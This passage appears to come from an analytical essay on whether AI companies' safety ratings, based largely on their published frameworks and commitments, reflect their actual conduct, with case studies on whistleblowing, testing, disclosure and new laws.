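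Several things besides good writing could explain that second result. The Forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Its members also earned a point (3.3 percentage points) largely for belonging, because the Forum shares information about risks. Most importantly, the White House promises suit companies that build frontier models. Several signatories mostly don't build models, so a promise to protect unreleased model weights hardly applied to them.

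Size alone isn't enough for a high score. Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple kept the fewest promises, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, but as far as the researchers could tell, it kept only 53.3% of its promises to the White House. If a strong documentation team raised scores everywhere, IBM should have done well on both measures, since both rely on what companies publish.

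Knowing what a rater looks for may help a firm's score more than its size does. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third of twelve in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues gave it 38% in risk governance, second only to Anthropic. These results are the clearest sign in any of the ratings that good advice on what to write raises a document score. But G42 is only one company, and it may do what its framework describes.

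Governance is also the dimension where better writing could raise scores the most. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each governance criterion would get 75%, while the median company got 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of AI may not exist yet. A company could quickly copy a description of an audit committee, but setting up one that can stop a release would take much longer.

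Companies that answer surveys and write thorough documents may do so simply because they are careful. One way to test this is to look at benchmarks, which a survey answer can't change. Across the four sets of benchmarks, the four respondents with scores had an average place of 3.5 out of seven, compared with 4.7 for the three non-respondents. That supports the explanation only weakly. Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey, placed above Z.ai and Google DeepMind, which did.

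Cooperating probably gains a company some marks it wouldn't otherwise get, and is probably also a weak sign that the company takes safety seriously. The extra marks matter most between companies with similar scores, such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Whether good documents go with good conduct

Whistleblowing allows the most direct comparison of policy and conduct, because the Future of Life Institute scored companies' policies and separately collected their records. Its reviewers concluded that the record did not match the policy at three of the four companies with substantial policies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not Anthropic). Among the five companies that scored 1.0 or less for their policy, they found a mismatch only at Alibaba.

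On its face, this suggests that a good policy is a bad sign. But a company without a policy can't contradict it, and the companies with good policies are big American employers whose disputes reach courts and newspapers. The four cases also differ in strength:

- **Meta** has the firmest evidence against it. Besides the arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, the US labour relations board found some of its earlier non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal.
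- **OpenAI** had public disputes in 2024 over non-disparagement clauses and terms that could claw back departing employees' shares. It gave a different reason for firing an executive who had opposed its erotica feature.
- **Google DeepMind's** record consists mainly of complaints. An AI engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. A judge rejected the sales employee's whistleblowing claim.
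- **Alibaba** scored 0.5 for its policy, so there was hardly a good document to contradict. It also dismissed ten other employees for publicising the 2021 assault allegation.

That leaves Meta as the one clear case of a respectable policy alongside conduct that undermines it, and OpenAI as a probable one.

A good document can even result from bad conduct. OpenAI, which was embarrassed over its non-disclosure agreements in 2024, now gets 7 out of 10 for stating that such agreements can't block safety reports. xAI began publishing the instructions that steer Grok after two unauthorised changes to them in 2025. One led Grok to censor political content, and the other led it to make racially charged statements. xAI and Anthropic are the only two companies that publish such instructions, which counts in xAI's favour under Information Sharing. xAI promised to keep the published instructions up to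 date, but the Institute, which collected evidence until June 2026, recorded the last update as December 2025.

The whistleblowing scores also show which parts of a policy are easy to write. Anthropic got 10 out of 10 for AI-specific protections, such as covering staff who report a breach of its safety framework. It got 3 for how it investigates reports and zero for system governance, which includes tracking results and having outsiders certify the system. OpenAI got 6, 6 and zero in the same three categories. Meta got 8, 2 and 2, with its governance points coming from staff training. Companies do worst on the points that would show whether the policy works. If raters gave those points more weight, it would be harder for a company to score well through text alone.

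Beyond whistleblowing, the Institute's report treats stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That judgment concerns Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Reviewers compared reassuring statements by their leaders with the companies' commercial behaviour and lobbying. They noted that OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 53 and changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They found Google "largely uncooperative on policy", despite the warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. These cases show a gap between speeches and conduct, but they are weaker evidence about frameworks, which contain specific procedures.

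Frameworks predict one kind of conduct, testing models for dangerous capabilities. The five companies with a framework got between a C+ and a D- for Risk Assessment, and the four without one all got an F. Companies with better framework grades mostly did better on testing, although OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic despite a slightly worse framework grade. But framework grades barely predict the order below the top three on Current Harms.

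Writing down which tests to run may lead companies to run them, or companies that already test may find frameworks easy to write. It is also possible that the same staff write the framework and the system card, and that reviewers learn about the tests mostly from the system card. Meta's record suggests that a company can publish a framework well before it does the testing. In July 2025 SaferAI placed Meta third among the five American developers, while AI Lab Watch gave it 1% for risk assessment. By June 2026 reviewers were crediting Meta with more internal and external tests, although new laws may have prompted this as much as its framework did.

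### What SaferAI admits about its method

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI acknowledge that, because they take frameworks at face value, they may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. They add that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Without independent audits, nobody outside a company can tell whether its practices match its documents.

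xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft framework's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and a month later xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version. Whatever xAI's reasons, a rater who read only the final version would not know that the company had just exceeded a limit it had proposed for itself.

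Because the method doesn't assess quality, a company that commits to outside audits scores well even if it picks auditors who lack the skill or independence to find problems. SaferAI publishes its reasoning, so readers can challenge a doubtful score, but this doesn't address poor follow-through or badly designed processes.

Scoring documents can also underrate a company that leaves out details for good reasons, such as to avoid helping thieves find security weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose criteria companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the written framework probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable defence for most of their criteria, but less so for security, where Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could make model weights easier to steal.

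SaferAI removed one advantage for firms that publish a lot when it stopped counting research papers and system cards. Google DeepMind dropped in the same round of ratings, so it may have been helped by the volume of its publications, but SaferAI also changed its scale, which makes this hard to confirm.

### The case for scoring documents

Document scores are easier to verify than conduct scores because anyone can check them against the text. Conduct scores depend partly on undecided lawsuits and on incidents that companies may not have found. Although rating documents may unfairly favour companies that write well, rating conduct unfairly favours those that are good at keeping quiet.

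Written promises also make retreats visible. Reviewers could criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments only because earlier versions were public. DeepSeek has never published a framework, so it can't draw the same criticism. Stelling and colleagues make the same argument about risk tolerance. A company that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine that limit or see when the company raises it.

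Plans also matter because a conduct score covers only what has already happened. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that this may not work for the most severe AI risks, because some harms could be irreversible or global and because models may become dangerous before adequate safeguards exist. A company might have a spotless record the day before it releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and its safety framework would be one of the few places to look for a warning.

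This is a strong argument for reading frameworks, but it depends on companies following them, and OpenAI's poorly monitored tests in July 2026 are a reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI's framework still gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to, which they would otherwise have lacked.

Some laws now make documents a legal obligation. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the authorities a framework that meets set criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta has declined.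 None of the three Chinese developers has taken a public position.

A $1 million fine, the maximum, is unlikely to deter companies of this size by itself. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion, 250,000 times that amount. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more, because customers, investors and people suing the company could use the finding against it.

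Binding documents also give companies an incentive to write vaguely. It is harder to show that a company broke a vague promise, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". Document ratings counter this incentive because SaferAI gives lower scores for discretionary wording, so a company that wants a good rating has to make the kind of commitment a regulator could enforce. If raters stopped scoring documents, companies would have less reason to be specific.

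Ratings of this kind have some record of usefulness outside AI. Since 2015 the group Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecoms and technology companies on how they respect users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the 2018 edition by Kogen, who used the group's internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information that they could use. This shows that campaigners benefit from such rankings, but not that companies with higher scores treated their users better. AI safety ratings lack evidence of that kind too.

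Independent audits would help most with the problem that SaferAI describes, because an auditor with access to a company could compare its framework with what its staff do. Illinois has passed a law, Senate Bill 315, that requires audits. The Institute's reviewers warn that such laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously, since a company with a good documentation team could also learn to satisfy an undemanding auditor with paperwork.
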